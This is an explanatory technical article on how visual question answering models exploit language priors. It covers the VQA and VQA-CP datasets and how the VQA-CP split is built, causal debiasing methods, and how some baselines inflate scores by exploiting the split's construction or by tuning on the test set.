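# Testing visual question answering models for language priors: out-of-distribution splits and the causal methods meant to remove the priors

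## What a language prior is and why an ordinary test set hides it

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. For example, given a photograph of people near a stovetop and the question "What room are they in?", the right answer is "kitchen". *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its usual form and introduced a dataset far larger than earlier ones, now called VQA v1. It has about 205,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with three questions for each. Crowd workers wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and were instructed to stump a "smart robot" with something any person could answer from the picture. Ten other workers answered each question. Nearly 90% of the answers are a single word, and about 38% of the questions take "yes" or "no". Papers usually report accuracy separately for yes/no questions, number questions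 and all other questions.

### How a model picks an answer and how the score works

Because the answers are so short, researchers of that period treated VQA as classification. The model scored every answer on a fixed list of frequent training answers and returned the one with the highest score. The 2015 models had a list of 1,000 answers. Most later work against language priors builds on UpDn (for "bottom-up top-down attention"), whose list contains the 3,129 correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced UpDn, and *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) gave its full specification.

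UpDn works in four steps. An object detector, trained beforehand, finds up to 100 regions in the image and turns each one into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A recurrent network turns the first 14 words of the question into a single vector *q*. A small attention network then compares *q* with each region and assigns the region a weight, and the weighted sum of the regions gives one image vector *v̂*. Finally the model combines the two:

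*h* = *f*<sub>q</sub>(*q*) ∘ *f*<sub>v</sub>(*v̂*)

Here *f*<sub>q</sub> and *f*<sub>v</sub> are learned layers and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An output layer converts *h* into a score between 0 and 1 for each candidate answer. A single UpDn model reached 63.2% on the validation set of VQA v2, the successor dataset, and an ensemble of 30 won the 2017 VQA Challenge with 70.3%.

This calculation does not require the image to affect the answer. If the question alone predicts the answer well, *f*<sub>v</sub> can produce nearly the same output for every image, and training will still reduce the error.

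The accuracy measure allows for disagreement among the ten annotators. An answer that *n* of them gave earns min(*n*/3, 1), so three matching annotators are enough for full marks under this formula. The official score averages the result over the ten ways of leaving one annotator out, and *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) gives the full formula. Suppose the question is "What color is the hydrant?" and six annotators write "yellow", two "black and yellow", one "gold" and one "black". A model that answers "yellow" earns 1. "Black and yellow" earns 0.6 on average, because leaving out either of its two supporters gives 1/3 and leaving out any of the other eight annotators gives 2/3. By the same calculation, "gold" earns 0.3.

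This lenient scoring helps a model that guesses. If six annotators answer "yes" and four answer "no", both answers earn full marks. In VQA v1, about 59% of the answers to yes/no questions were "yes", yet a program that always answered "yes" scored 71% on them.

### Where the priors come from

A language prior is the set of answers a model predicts from the wording of a question alone, because those answers often followed that wording in training. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found strong priors in VQA v1. The answer "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those that begin "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87%.

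Some of this regularity is true of the world, where most bananas are yellow. The rest comes from how people collected the data. Annotators wrote their questions while looking at the picture, so they mostly asked whether there was a clock tower when there was one. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, noticed that "What covers the ground?" appears only with pictures of snow. Annotators also sometimes ask about something because it is missing, such as leaves on a bare tree. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, found 22 questions about clip-art scenes that began "Are there leaves on", and always answering "no" scored 98% on them.

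The difference matters outside the benchmark. Bananas are yellow in most photographs, so a model that assumes they are will usually be right. But a model that assumes a clock tower is present whenever someone asks about one is reliable only if the person asking has already seen the picture. One of the uses proposed for VQA in 2015 was to help people with impaired vision, who often haven't seen the picture they are asking about.

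### What a random split rewards, and what a blind model measures

Most datasets assign examples to training and test at random. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) states formally that such a split is independent of question, image and answer, so the answers have almost the same distribution in both sets. If the answer to 41% of "What sport is" questions in training is "tennis", the same is true of about 41% of them in the test set. A model that has only learned to answer "tennis" to these questions gets about 41% of them right. A model that recognizes tennis rackets may score no higher on them, so the overall score does not show which of the two a researcher has built.

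The usual check for a language prior is a blind model, which sees the question but not the image. In 2015 Agrawal and colleagues trained one on VQA v1, and it scored 50.4%, against 57.8% for the same network with the image. People scored 40.8% without the image and 83.3% with it. The people knew at least as much about the world as the network did, so some of its lead of about ten points over people without the image must come from knowing the dataset, including which questions the annotators liked to ask and which wording of an answer was common (scoring requires an exact match).

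A blind model's score measures how many points a model can earn on the test without using the images. It doesn't show how a particular model that is given the images earns its points. A model that scores 57.8% might use every image carefully and still often answer wrong.

Testers still run this check on large pretrained models, but instead of training a question-only copy, they ask the same model each question with and without the image. For models that cannot run without an image, *HumanVQA* (2026) substituted a uniform gray one. Across its 960 items, which come with answer options, models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 questions to five current models without the image, and at least one model was right on 2,190 of the questions (46%). Some of that 46% is luck, because each question got five attempts and more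 than half of the questions are multiple-choice or yes/no. Scores without the image were much lower on the base questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), at 5–9%, compared with 40–69% with the image. How well models can guess the answers depends heavily on who wrote the questions and how.

To learn whether a model given an image uses it, a tester has to ask the same question about different images. Agrawal and colleagues did this in 2016 with the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 different images in the VQA v1 validation set. For 56% of those questions, a standard model without attention gave the same answer on at least half of the images. For the two attention models they tested, the figures were 42% and 40%. This repetition did not lower accuracy on the benchmark. On questions where the standard model gave the same answer for just over half of the images, its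 accuracy was 56%, slightly above its overall 54%. For MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, the corresponding figures were 73% and 60%.

### Paired images in VQA v2

The obvious fix is to give every question two pictures with different answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this first, on yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, which workers could edit until the answer flipped. On the original test set, their best model scored 79.2% and a blind model scored 78.9%. They then counted a question as correct only if the model got both scenes right. A blind model gives both scenes the same answer, so it scores zero. The model that had scored 79.2% got 9.8%, and 34.7% after training on the paired scenes.

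Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and to all kinds of question to build VQA v2. Photographs are harder to edit, so workers searched for suitable ones instead. A worker saw the question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph. The first worker found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. A typical failure was "What color is the banana?", because the bananas in the similar photographs were also yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common of the ten new answers was the same as the old answer.

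The pairing spread the answers more evenly within question types, which are groups of questions that share their first few words. The entropy of the answers, which measures this evenness, rose by 56%. The table gives the accuracy that Goyal and colleagues measured on the validation sets.

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
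| Always "yes" | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Blind network | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| Similar network with the image | 54.4 | 47.6 | 51.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

Every model except the one that always answers "yes" lost about six or seven points when it was tested on v2 instead of v1 without retraining. Some of that loss came from priors that no longer helped, and some may have come from harder images, because each new photograph closely resembles an old one. The gap between the blind network and MCB widened from 12 points to 16, so the image mattered more in v2.

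But 43% is a lot for a network that cannot see. Pairing limits a blind model to roughly half marks on paired questions, but the model can still get that half, and the unpaired 22% of questions keep their old bias. Most importantly, as Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, the training and test sets of v2 still resemble each other, so whatever prior remains in training still helps at test time. They measured this by always giving the most common training answer for the question type, which scored 35.1% on v1 and 32.1% on v2. To address the problem, they created VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors"), which divides the same data so that the usual answers differ between training and test.

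Average accuracy can hide how often a model fails on the pairs. An attention model that Goyal and colleagues trained on v2 scored 54.6% by the ordinary measure, but it answered correctly for both images in only 17.7% of pairs and gave both images the same answer in 49.4%.

### Harmful and useful priors

A model should use some of the information in a question's wording. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) separates "bad" language bias from "good" language context. Suppose a photograph shows green bananas and the question is "What color are the bananas?" The wording narrows the candidate answers to colors, ruling out "tennis", "2" and nearly everything else, and this is correct whatever the photograph shows. The wording also makes the model favor "yellow" over "green", which is wrong for this photograph. Both effects come from the same words and pass through the same network,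 so it is hard to remove one without the other. A method that discards everything the question contributes by itself will also discard the narrowing to colors.

Relying on a language prior is sometimes reasonable. If a banana is in deep shadow, "yellow" is a sensible guess for its color, and a person would make it too. A prior does harm when it outweighs clearly visible evidence, or when the answer frequencies the model learned in training no longer hold where it is used.

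### Causal graphs, and setting a value instead of observing it

Many of the methods for removing harmful priors use the language of causal inference. One idea behind them is the causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects, with no loops. Niu and colleagues draw one for VQA with four nodes: the question Q, the image V, the combined knowledge K that a model extracts from both, and the answer A. Arrows run from Q and V to K, from K to A, and directly from Q and V to A. The language prior here is the direct arrow from Q to A, while the influence of the question and image read together passes through K. The graph is an assumption that researchers make before they compute anything, and different arrows lead to a different correction.

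The second idea is intervention, which means setting a variable to a value instead of observing the value it happens to take. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives the example of a barometer. High readings go together with good weather, so someone who observes a high reading should expect sunshine. Someone who pushes the needle up by hand learns nothing about the weather, because the barometer does not affect it. On the graph, setting a variable deletes every arrow that points into it and leaves the others alone. Setting X to x is written do(X = x). According to *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025), the average of Y among cases that happen to have X = x differs from its average under do(X = x) whenever X and Y share a common cause that the analysis has not controlled for. Such a common cause is called a confounder.

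In VQA v1, the observed answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time. If the question were instead set by asking it about photographs drawn at random, the share of "yes" answers would fall to the share of photographs that contain a clock, which is surely far smaller. The two differ because the image is a common cause: the clock in it both prompted the annotator's question and determined the answer. Niu and colleagues' causal graph has no arrow from the image (V) to the question (Q), so in that graph the distribution of answers is the same whether the question is observed or set. Other methods add a common cause to the graph, which makes the two distributions differ.

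## Building a split in which the usual answers change

Agrawal and colleagues made the usual answers differ between training and test by redividing the existing examples of the two VQA datasets. Researchers call a split like this, in which questions and answers go together differently in the two sets, an out-of-distribution (OOD) split. The new splits, VQA-CP v1 and VQA-CP v2, appeared at a 2018 conference. By 2020, according to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, VQA-CP had become the standard OOD benchmark for visual question answering.

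### The procedure, step by step

1. Merge the training and validation sets of the original dataset. The official test set is no use here, because the later steps need its answers and the organizers keep those private. For VQA v2 the merged pool has 658,111 questions: 443,757 from training and 214,354 from validation, according to *Language bias in Visual Question Answering* (2021).
2. Group the questions by question type and correct answer. The dataset comes with 65 question types, such as "how many" and "what color is the". "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" joins "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white". "What color is the dog?" with the answer "black" goes into a different group.
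3. Go through the groups one at a time. Put the current group into the test set, unless it is already in the training set. Then list the words that occur in the question types and answers of the test groups but not yet in those of the training groups. Among the groups that have no place yet, find the one that contains the most words on this list, and put it into the training set.
4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of all questions, and put the remaining groups into the training set.

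Here is the procedure on six invented groups with 660 questions in total, so the test set should hold about 220.

| Group | Question type | Answer | Questions | Ends up in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | what color is the | red | 100 | test |
| 2 | is there a | yes | 120 | test |
| 3 | what is the color of the | red | 40 | training |
| 4 | what color is the | white | 180 | training |
| 5 | is there a | no | 150 | training |
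| 6 | are these | yes | 70 | training |

The loop first puts group 1 into the test set. The training set must now cover the words "what", "color", "is", "the" and "red". Group 3 contains all five and group 4 only four, so group 3 goes into training. The loop then puts group 2 into the test set. The training set already has "is" but still lacks "there", "a" and "yes". Group 5 contains two of these and group 6 only one, so group 5 goes into training. The test set has now reached 220 questions, so groups 4 and 6 go into training, and group 6 happens to contain the missing "yes".

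After the split, every "What color is the" question in training has the answer "white" and every one in the test set has the answer "red". A model that has learned to answer "white" from the wording gets all of those test questions wrong. The training set still contains "red" and "yes" as answers to questions that begin differently. The order of the groups affects the split. If the loop had started with group 4, "white" would have gone into the test set.

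On the real data, the procedure gives VQA-CP v2 about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, and VQA-CP v1 about 245,000 and 125,000. The loop tracks only words in question types and answers, so Agrawal and colleagues checked afterwards how many of the other words in the test questions also appear in training. In v2, 99.01% of the distinct words in the test questions, leaving out words like "is" and "the", occur in the training questions. In the same split, 95.72% of the test answers are among the 1,000 most frequent training answers, so a classifier limited to those 1,000 cannot produce the rest.

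The usual answers did change. The examples below come from Agrawal and colleagues, except the banana example, which comes from *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021).

| Question | Version | Common in training | Most common in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sport ... | v1 | tennis | skiing |
| What sport ... | v2 | tennis | baseball |
| What color ... | v1 | white, red | black |
| What color ... | v2 | white, black | red |
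| Is there a ... | v1 | no | yes |
| What color is the banana? | v2 | yellow | green |

Later papers sometimes mix up the two versions. *MUTANT* (2020) lists 245,000 training questions for v2, but that is the figure for v1. *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* gives "black" as the most common test answer to "what color" questions in v2, but Agrawal and colleagues' plots show "red" for v2 and "black" for v1.

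### What stays the same and what changes

The split works as a control because it leaves most of the problem unchanged. The training and test sets even share most of their photographs. The original training and validation sets have about 123,000 images between them, while VQA-CP v2 has about 121,000 in training and 98,000 in test, so nearly every test image also appears in training with other questions. This happens because the split sorts questions by type and answer, so two questions about one photograph can easily end up in different sets.

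Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) tested whether a model could benefit from having already seen the test photographs. Their *C-VQA*, an earlier re-split of VQA v1, has the same overlap between training and test photographs. They divided the merged data at random, so that the same photograph could appear in both training and test sets, and retrained a simple network. Its accuracy was only about 1% higher than with the original division.

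The split deliberately changes the link between question type and answer. The photographs and words in the test set are familiar, so strange scenes or unknown vocabulary are unlikely to explain a failure. Agrawal and colleagues reasoned that a model that answers from the image should recognize black in a test photograph even if "white" was the most common answer to color questions in training.

The control is imperfect, though, because moving whole groups also strengthens the training prior. In the invented example, "white" was the answer to 180 of the 280 "What color is the" questions (64%) before the split, and it is the answer to all of them in the resulting training set. VQA v2 is especially vulnerable because its paired images had made "yes" and "no" about equally likely. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that VQA-CP breaks that balance. The mix of questions can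 also shift. In the example, the test set has no "are these" questions.

### More than a swap of proportions

VQA-CP is often explained as a swap of answer frequencies between the training and test data. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of benchmarks, gives the example of training data in which 80% of the bananas are yellow and test data in which 20% are.

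The procedure that builds VQA-CP does not use answer frequency to divide the questions. It puts all "What color is the" questions with the answer "yellow" on the same side of the split, so none appear on the other side. Since "green" is the most common test answer to "What color is the banana?", the training set has no "What color is the" question whose correct answer is "green", whether it asks about a banana or a bus. With an 80/20 skew, a training method could give more weight to the rare green bananas, but VQA-CP has no training examples of them with that wording. Green bananas may still appear in training under a different opening, such as "What is the color of the".

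A program that always gives the most common training answer for the question type should therefore score zero on the test set, but it scores 8.76%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among the annotators. A question that six annotators answered with "yes" and four with "no" is grouped as a "yes" question, but under the lenient scoring rule a model that answers "no" still earns full marks. The breakdown by answer type fits this explanation. The program scores 19.36% on yes/no questions, where a dissenting annotator has only one other answer to choose, 11.70% on numbers, and 2.39% on the remaining questions, where dissenting annotators can give many different answers. So a model that scores 19% on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v2 has done no better than a program that ignores the image and most of the question.

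### The first results

Agrawal and colleagues trained one copy of each model on VQA v2 and another on VQA-CP v2, then tested each copy on the held-out set of the same dataset. They added two models to those in the earlier comparison of v1 with v2. Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) use the question to pick out parts of the image in two rounds. Neural Module Networks (NMN) parse the question and assemble a network for it from small modules that each do one job, such as finding a dog or counting. The last column gives accuracy on VQA-CP v2 as a share of accuracy on VQA v2.

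| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 | 27% |
| Blind network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 | 37% |
| Similar network with the image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 | 38% |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 | 48% |
| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 | 53% |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 | 61% |

Adding the image to the blind network raised accuracy by 8.6 points on VQA v2 but only 3.8 on VQA-CP v2. On the latter, the network with the image mostly repeated the blind network's mistakes or made new ones.

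On number questions, all six rows fall between 11.1% and 12.0%, including the one for the model that sees no images. MCB, the strongest model, dropped from 37.5% to 12.0%. On yes/no questions, the four models that use images scored 34% to 41%, worse than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so something must be pulling them toward the wrong answer. On the remaining questions, MCB kept most of its accuracy (51.8% to 40.6%), while SAN lost half (43.8% to 21.7%).

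The drops are also concentrated in particular question types. On VQA-CP v2, all the models lost more than ten points on types including "is it", "are there", "how many people are in", "what color is the" and "what animal is". The largest drop was on VQA-CP v1, where all of them lost about 70 points on "is there a" questions. The usual answer to those was "no" in training but "yes" in the test set, and the models kept answering "no".

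SAN was slightly more accurate than NMN on VQA v2 (52.02% to 51.62%) but less accurate on VQA-CP v2 (24.96% to 27.47%), so someone choosing between them on the ordinary benchmark would have picked the model that does worse when the priors change. NMN still lost nearly half of its accuracy, although its designers meant it to break a question into steps. Agrawal and colleagues suspect this is because NMN also has a recurrent network that reads the whole question, bypassing the modules, and can store the priors.

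### Would another split give the same result?

The split depends on the order of the groups, so a single split could be unrepresentative. Agrawal and colleagues built three more versions of VQA-CP v2 with different random seeds. Together, the four test sets cover 84% of the dataset. They trained SAN and GVQA, their own model, which limits how the question can influence the answer, on all four versions.

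| Version of the split | SAN | GVQA | GVQA's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.96 | 31.30 | 6.34 |
| 2 | 26.07 | 32.40 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 22.69 | 33.78 | 11.09 |
| 4 | 24.19 | 28.99 | 4.80 |
| Average | 24.48 | 31.62 | 7.14 |

SAN did badly on every split, so its fall from 52% does not depend on one unlucky division. GVQA beat it each time, by 7.14 points on average with a standard error of 1.36, but the lead ranged from 4.8 to 11.1 points. Some of that spread will be ordinary variation between training runs, and the results do not show how much comes from the split itself.

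The headline results come from split 1, as does the SAN score that later papers copy. Small differences should be read with caution, because SAN's score moved by 3.4 points between splits, more than the 2.5 points that separate it from NMN. There is other evidence for NMN's lead, since it also beats SAN on VQA-CP v1 (29.64 to 26.88) and on C-VQA (49.05 to 45.25). A method that leads by one or two points on a single split usually has no such support.

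### The choices a builder faces

The most important choice is what to group the questions by. C-VQA uses the same data as VQA-CP v1 and almost the same greedy loop, but its groups are narrower. Its procedure first reduces every question to its key words, so that "What color are the cones?" and "What is the color of the cones?" both become "what, color, cone", and then groups questions by these key words and the answer. If the test set has red plates, the training set has none, but it may well have red stop lights. A model that has learned that "red" is a common answer to color questions can still use this on the test set.

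| Model | VQA v1 | C-VQA | VQA-CP v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMN | 54.83 | 49.05 | 29.64 |
| SAN | 55.86 | 45.25 | 26.88 |
| MCB | 60.97 | 54.15 | 34.39 |

C-VQA's creators have described it in conflicting ways. The 2017 paper reported that the answers per question type differ significantly between training and test, with "tennis" the most common sport in training and "skiing" in test. The VQA-CP paper later stated that they do not change much. MCB lost 7 points on C-VQA, compared with 27 on VQA-CP v1, which suggests that the later description is closer to the truth, at least for the question types that make up most of the data.

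Neither grouping accounts for shortcuts that depend on other features. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, list nine candidates, including a single key word in the question, an object in the image, and combinations of these. If "tennis" is always the right answer when a "what sport is" question comes with a picture containing a racket, a model can learn to detect the racket and ignore the game being played, and a split by question type alone will not reliably catch this.

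A builder also has to decide how large the shift should be. VQA-CP is near the extreme, since no pairing of question type and correct answer appears in both training and test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends offering several splits, from random to extreme, and varying the kind of shift as well as its size. Moving only part of each group would give a milder shift, something like the 80/20 swap of the popular description. Later benchmarks such as GQA-OOD, VQA-VS and VQA-CE leave the training data in its natural proportions. The first two test on rare answers, and VQA-CE tests on questions that simple rules get wrong.

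VQA-CP has a training set and a test set but no validation set, the data on which researchers tune a model and decide when to stop training. Each way of making one has a drawback. Questions held out from the training set share its priors, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how a model will do when the priors change. Questions taken from the test set reveal the new priors during tuning. GQA-OOD includes a validation set with shifted answers. Si and colleagues object that in real use nobody knows the new distribution in advance, and they want researchers to tune on ordinary data only. The old VQA v2 validation set is also unsuitable for checking a VQA-CP model on ordinary data, because the merge put many of its questions into the VQA-CP training set.

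### What a fall in accuracy proves

The 2018 results do not support Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj's argument that, because only the pairing of questions and answers changes, drops in performance "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning". The program that answers from the question type alone relies completely on the prior, yet it lost the fewest points, 23.30. MCB, the best model on both tests, lost almost the same, 23.38. SAN lost exactly as many points as the blind network. A model with low accuracy to begin with has fewer points to lose. Ranking the models by the share of accuracy they kept gives a more sensible order, with the program last and MCB first, but that share still does not separate the several causes of a drop.

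One of these is difficulty, since the test questions are different. Ye, Naseem and colleagues (2024), in *MedCFVQA*, applied greedy re-splitting to two sets of questions about medical images, SLAKE and RadVQA. They had good reason to re-split SLAKE, where the answer to "Are there abnormalities in this image?" is "yes" 59 times out of 60 in training and 12 times out of 12 in the test set. After the re-split, a standard model fell from 85.1% to 33.7% on SLAKE, but the same kind of model rose from 56.3% to 73.5% on RadVQA. Ye and colleagues do not discuss the rise. A re-split can evidently make a test easier, so it can also make one harder for reasons unrelated to priors.

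Accuracy also collapses on VQA-CP v2 because its training data has a stronger prior than that of VQA v2. The collapse shows how easily this kind of model comes to rely on a strong prior in its training data, but it does not measure how much the same model ignores the image when trained on VQA v2.

A model's wrong answers are better evidence of language priors than the size of its fall in accuracy. In C-VQA, SAN's accuracy fell 40.7 points on questions that begin "What room is". In training, the answers to these questions include "kitchen" and "bedroom" but never "living room", which is a correct answer in the test set. The models had seen "living room" in training as an answer to "Which room is this?", but they still tended to answer "kitchen". When a model's errors are the usual training answers for the same wording, and its yes/no accuracy is below chance, language priors are by far the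 best explanation.

A high score on the split is harder to interpret than a low one. The model may be using the image, or it may be relying on a shortcut that still works on the split. It may also have learned to favor answers that were rare in training, which raises its score on VQA-CP because the answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test set.

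## Scoring a model on the split fairly

By 2020, many methods with high scores on VQA-CP favored answers that were rare in training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* traced this to three common practices: researchers designed methods around the known construction of the split, chose the final version of a model by its score on the test set, and measured in-distribution accuracy on a second copy of the model, retrained on VQA v2. The paper's subtitle calls the result an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

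### Guessing the opposite of the training answers

Questions that begin "Is there a" show how much it helps to know how the split was built. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) reports that roughly 90% of the answers to these questions in the VQA-CP v1 training set are "no". Suppose that the training answers are 90% "no" and 10% "yes", and that the test set reverses these shares. A program counts the training answers and divides one by each share, which gives weights of 1.11 for "no" and 10 for "yes". It scales these weights to add up to one, which gives 10% for "no" and 90% for "yes", the same shares as in the test set. For each new question, it ignores the image and picks an answer at random with these probabilities.

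Its expected accuracy on the test set is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and on new questions drawn the same way as the training data it is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

A coin flip would score 50% on both. The program's 82% comes entirely from the knowledge that the test set reverses the priors.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* ran this program on the real VQA-CP v2, with a separate count for each of the 65 question types. It first discarded very rare answers, because dividing by their tiny shares would have given them very large weights. In VQA-CP, the rare "yes" answers that the program needs probably come from annotators who disagreed with the majority. The program scored 83.25% on the test set's yes/no questions and 49.30% on its number questions, more than any published method in the paper's comparison. It scored 0.02% on the other questions, because a random draw from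 about 1,100 answers is almost never correct.

An OOD test is meant to imitate a situation in which nobody knows how the answers will change. Someone deploying a VQA model cannot assume that new questions will reverse the training priors, so a method that depends on the reversal is not useful outside the benchmark.

Few methods invert the counts this openly. Some use the question-type labels that Agrawal and colleagues used to build the split. Others, such as RUBi and Learned-Mixin, reduce what the model learns from training questions that can be answered from the wording alone. Unshuffling, a 2020 method, can divide the training data by any feature, but its creators acknowledged that dividing it by question type gives the highest score on VQA-CP. Unshuffling might reduce other biases too, but this test set cannot measure that. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues concluded in *Reassessing Evaluation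 Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) that methods that rely on knowing how a split was built give an "inflated sense of progress".

### Choosing the model on the test set

Since VQA-CP has no validation set, nearly everyone used the test set to decide when to stop training and how strongly to apply a debiasing method.

Tuning on the test set does more damage on an OOD split than on a random one. With a random split, the settings that suit the test set are close to those that suit the training data, so tuning on the test set gains little. On VQA-CP the two can differ widely. When Grand and Belinkov trained an ordinary model on VQA-CP v1, its test performance began to fall after about 2,000 training steps, as it came to rely on the priors. Its performance on held-out questions with the training priors began to fall only after about 3,500 steps. Someone who uses the test score to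 decide when to stop training therefore gets a model they would not have chosen without the test answers.

A researcher who tries twenty strengths of a debiasing method and keeps the one with the best test score may also unintentionally select the one that reverses the priors most completely. Grand and Belinkov's method, which penalizes the main model when a question-only branch can guess the answer, depended heavily on such choices. With the penalty at full strength from the start, no setting they tried beat the ordinary model on the VQA-CP v2 test set. They then tried 28 schedules for introducing the penalty gradually. The best one, which they picked by its test score, scored 42.33%, against 38.80% for the ordinary model. They disclosed this and published results for a broad range of settings.

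### Retraining before the in-distribution check

A model that has overcome its priors should still do well on ordinary questions. The VQA v2 validation set overlaps with the VQA-CP training set, so most researchers checked this by training a second copy of the model on the VQA v2 training set. They reported its validation score next to the first copy's VQA-CP score.

The two copies can behave quite differently. Because "yes" and "no" are balanced in VQA v2, a method that inverts the priors changes little there. In the example above, a program that counts balanced training answers gives "yes" and "no" a weight of 50% each, and inverting these weights changes nothing.

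The real figures show the same effect. On held-out yes/no questions from the VQA-CP training set, a program that guesses in proportion to the training answers scored 70.10%, and the inverted program scored 55.36%. When both were retrained by counting the answers again on VQA v2, they scored 65.55% and 64.11%, so the gap shrank from almost 15 points to less than two.

### Three simple baselines

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* tested two more methods that nobody would want to use in practice. Both start from UpDn but exploit the split in different ways.

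The simpler one, top-answer masking, runs an ordinary trained UpDn, deletes the highest-scoring answer and returns the runner-up. For a yes/no question, the runner-up is nearly always the opposite answer.

The random-image regularizer, or RandImg, changes the training instead. It takes an UpDn model that has already trained normally for 25 epochs and continues with two kinds of example in equal numbers. One kind is the usual question *q* with its own image *v*. The other is the same question with the image features *ṽ* of a different question from the same batch. The model then minimizes

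Σ BCE(*f*(*q*, *v*), *a*) + λ Σ softmax(*f*(*q*, *ṽ*))[*k*]

BCE is the binary cross-entropy between the model's scores and the annotators' answers *a*, and *k* is the correct answer for the original image. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, so the second term is the share that *k* receives when the question is paired with the wrong image. The weight λ sets how much this term counts.

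Suppose the correct answer is "no", and with a random image the model gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of 0. If these were the only two answers, the share of "no", and so the penalty, would be 0.88. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the score of "no" or raising that of "yes", and swapping the two scores would reduce it to 0.12. The aim is reasonable, since a model shouldn't be confident when the image has nothing to do with the question. But most "Is there a" questions in training have the answer "no", so the penalty mostly pushes "no" down and "yes" up for that wording, and with a large λ the model learns to invert the prior.

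The table gives each method's accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, on 8,000 held-out VQA-CP training questions, and on VQA v2 after retraining.

| Method | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Held-out, all | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 37.62 | 31.98 |
| Inverted random guessing | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 | 27.52 |
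| UpDn | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| UpDn with RandImg, λ = 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| UpDn with RandImg, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

Discarding UpDn's top answer raises its test score by almost two points but more than halves its held-out score, so the change would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the test score.

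RandImg with λ = 12 scored higher on the test than any published method in the paper's comparison, the best of which reached 52.01%. It scored 16.6 points higher than plain UpDn on the test and 10.5 points lower on held-out questions. After retraining on VQA v2, the loss appears to be only 2.7 points. With λ = 5, the loss is 5.5 points on held-out questions and appears to be 0.7 after retraining. Raising λ from 5 to 12 lifts the test score by 4.2 points. The whole gain comes from yes/no and number questions, and accuracy on the remaining questions falls by 1.8 points. On yes/no questions, the model scores about the same as the blind inverted program.

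These test scores are somewhat inflated because the paper deliberately followed the usual practice of reporting each model at the epoch with the highest test accuracy.

An even higher score is possible without any new idea about vision. A simple classifier can tell from the question, with more than 99% accuracy, whether the answer will be yes/no, a number or something else. A tester could send the yes/no and number questions to the inverted program and the rest to an ordinary UpDn trained only on those other questions, which scores 45.96% on them. The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% are number questions and 56% are others, so the combination would score about 57%. It would answer 44% of the questions without using the image.

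### Gains on the other questions

Questions outside the yes/no and number categories have so many possible answers that guessing rarely works, so they are a better test of real improvement. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* collected results for models trained and tested only on these questions. The earlier methods Actively Seeking, Gradient Supervision and Unshuffling each used their own base model, so the table shows every method next to its own baseline.

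| Method | Test, baseline | Test, method | Held-out, baseline | Held-out, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively Seeking | 31.09 | 34.25 | 45.46 | 46.79 |
| Gradient Supervision | 43.33 | 44.70 | 54.74 | 56.10 |
| Unshuffling | 43.33 | 48.06 | 54.74 | 53.98 |
| RandImg, λ = 4 | 45.96 | 47.95 | 59.14 | 56.89 |
| Top answer masked | 45.96 | 22.87 | 59.14 | 22.68 |

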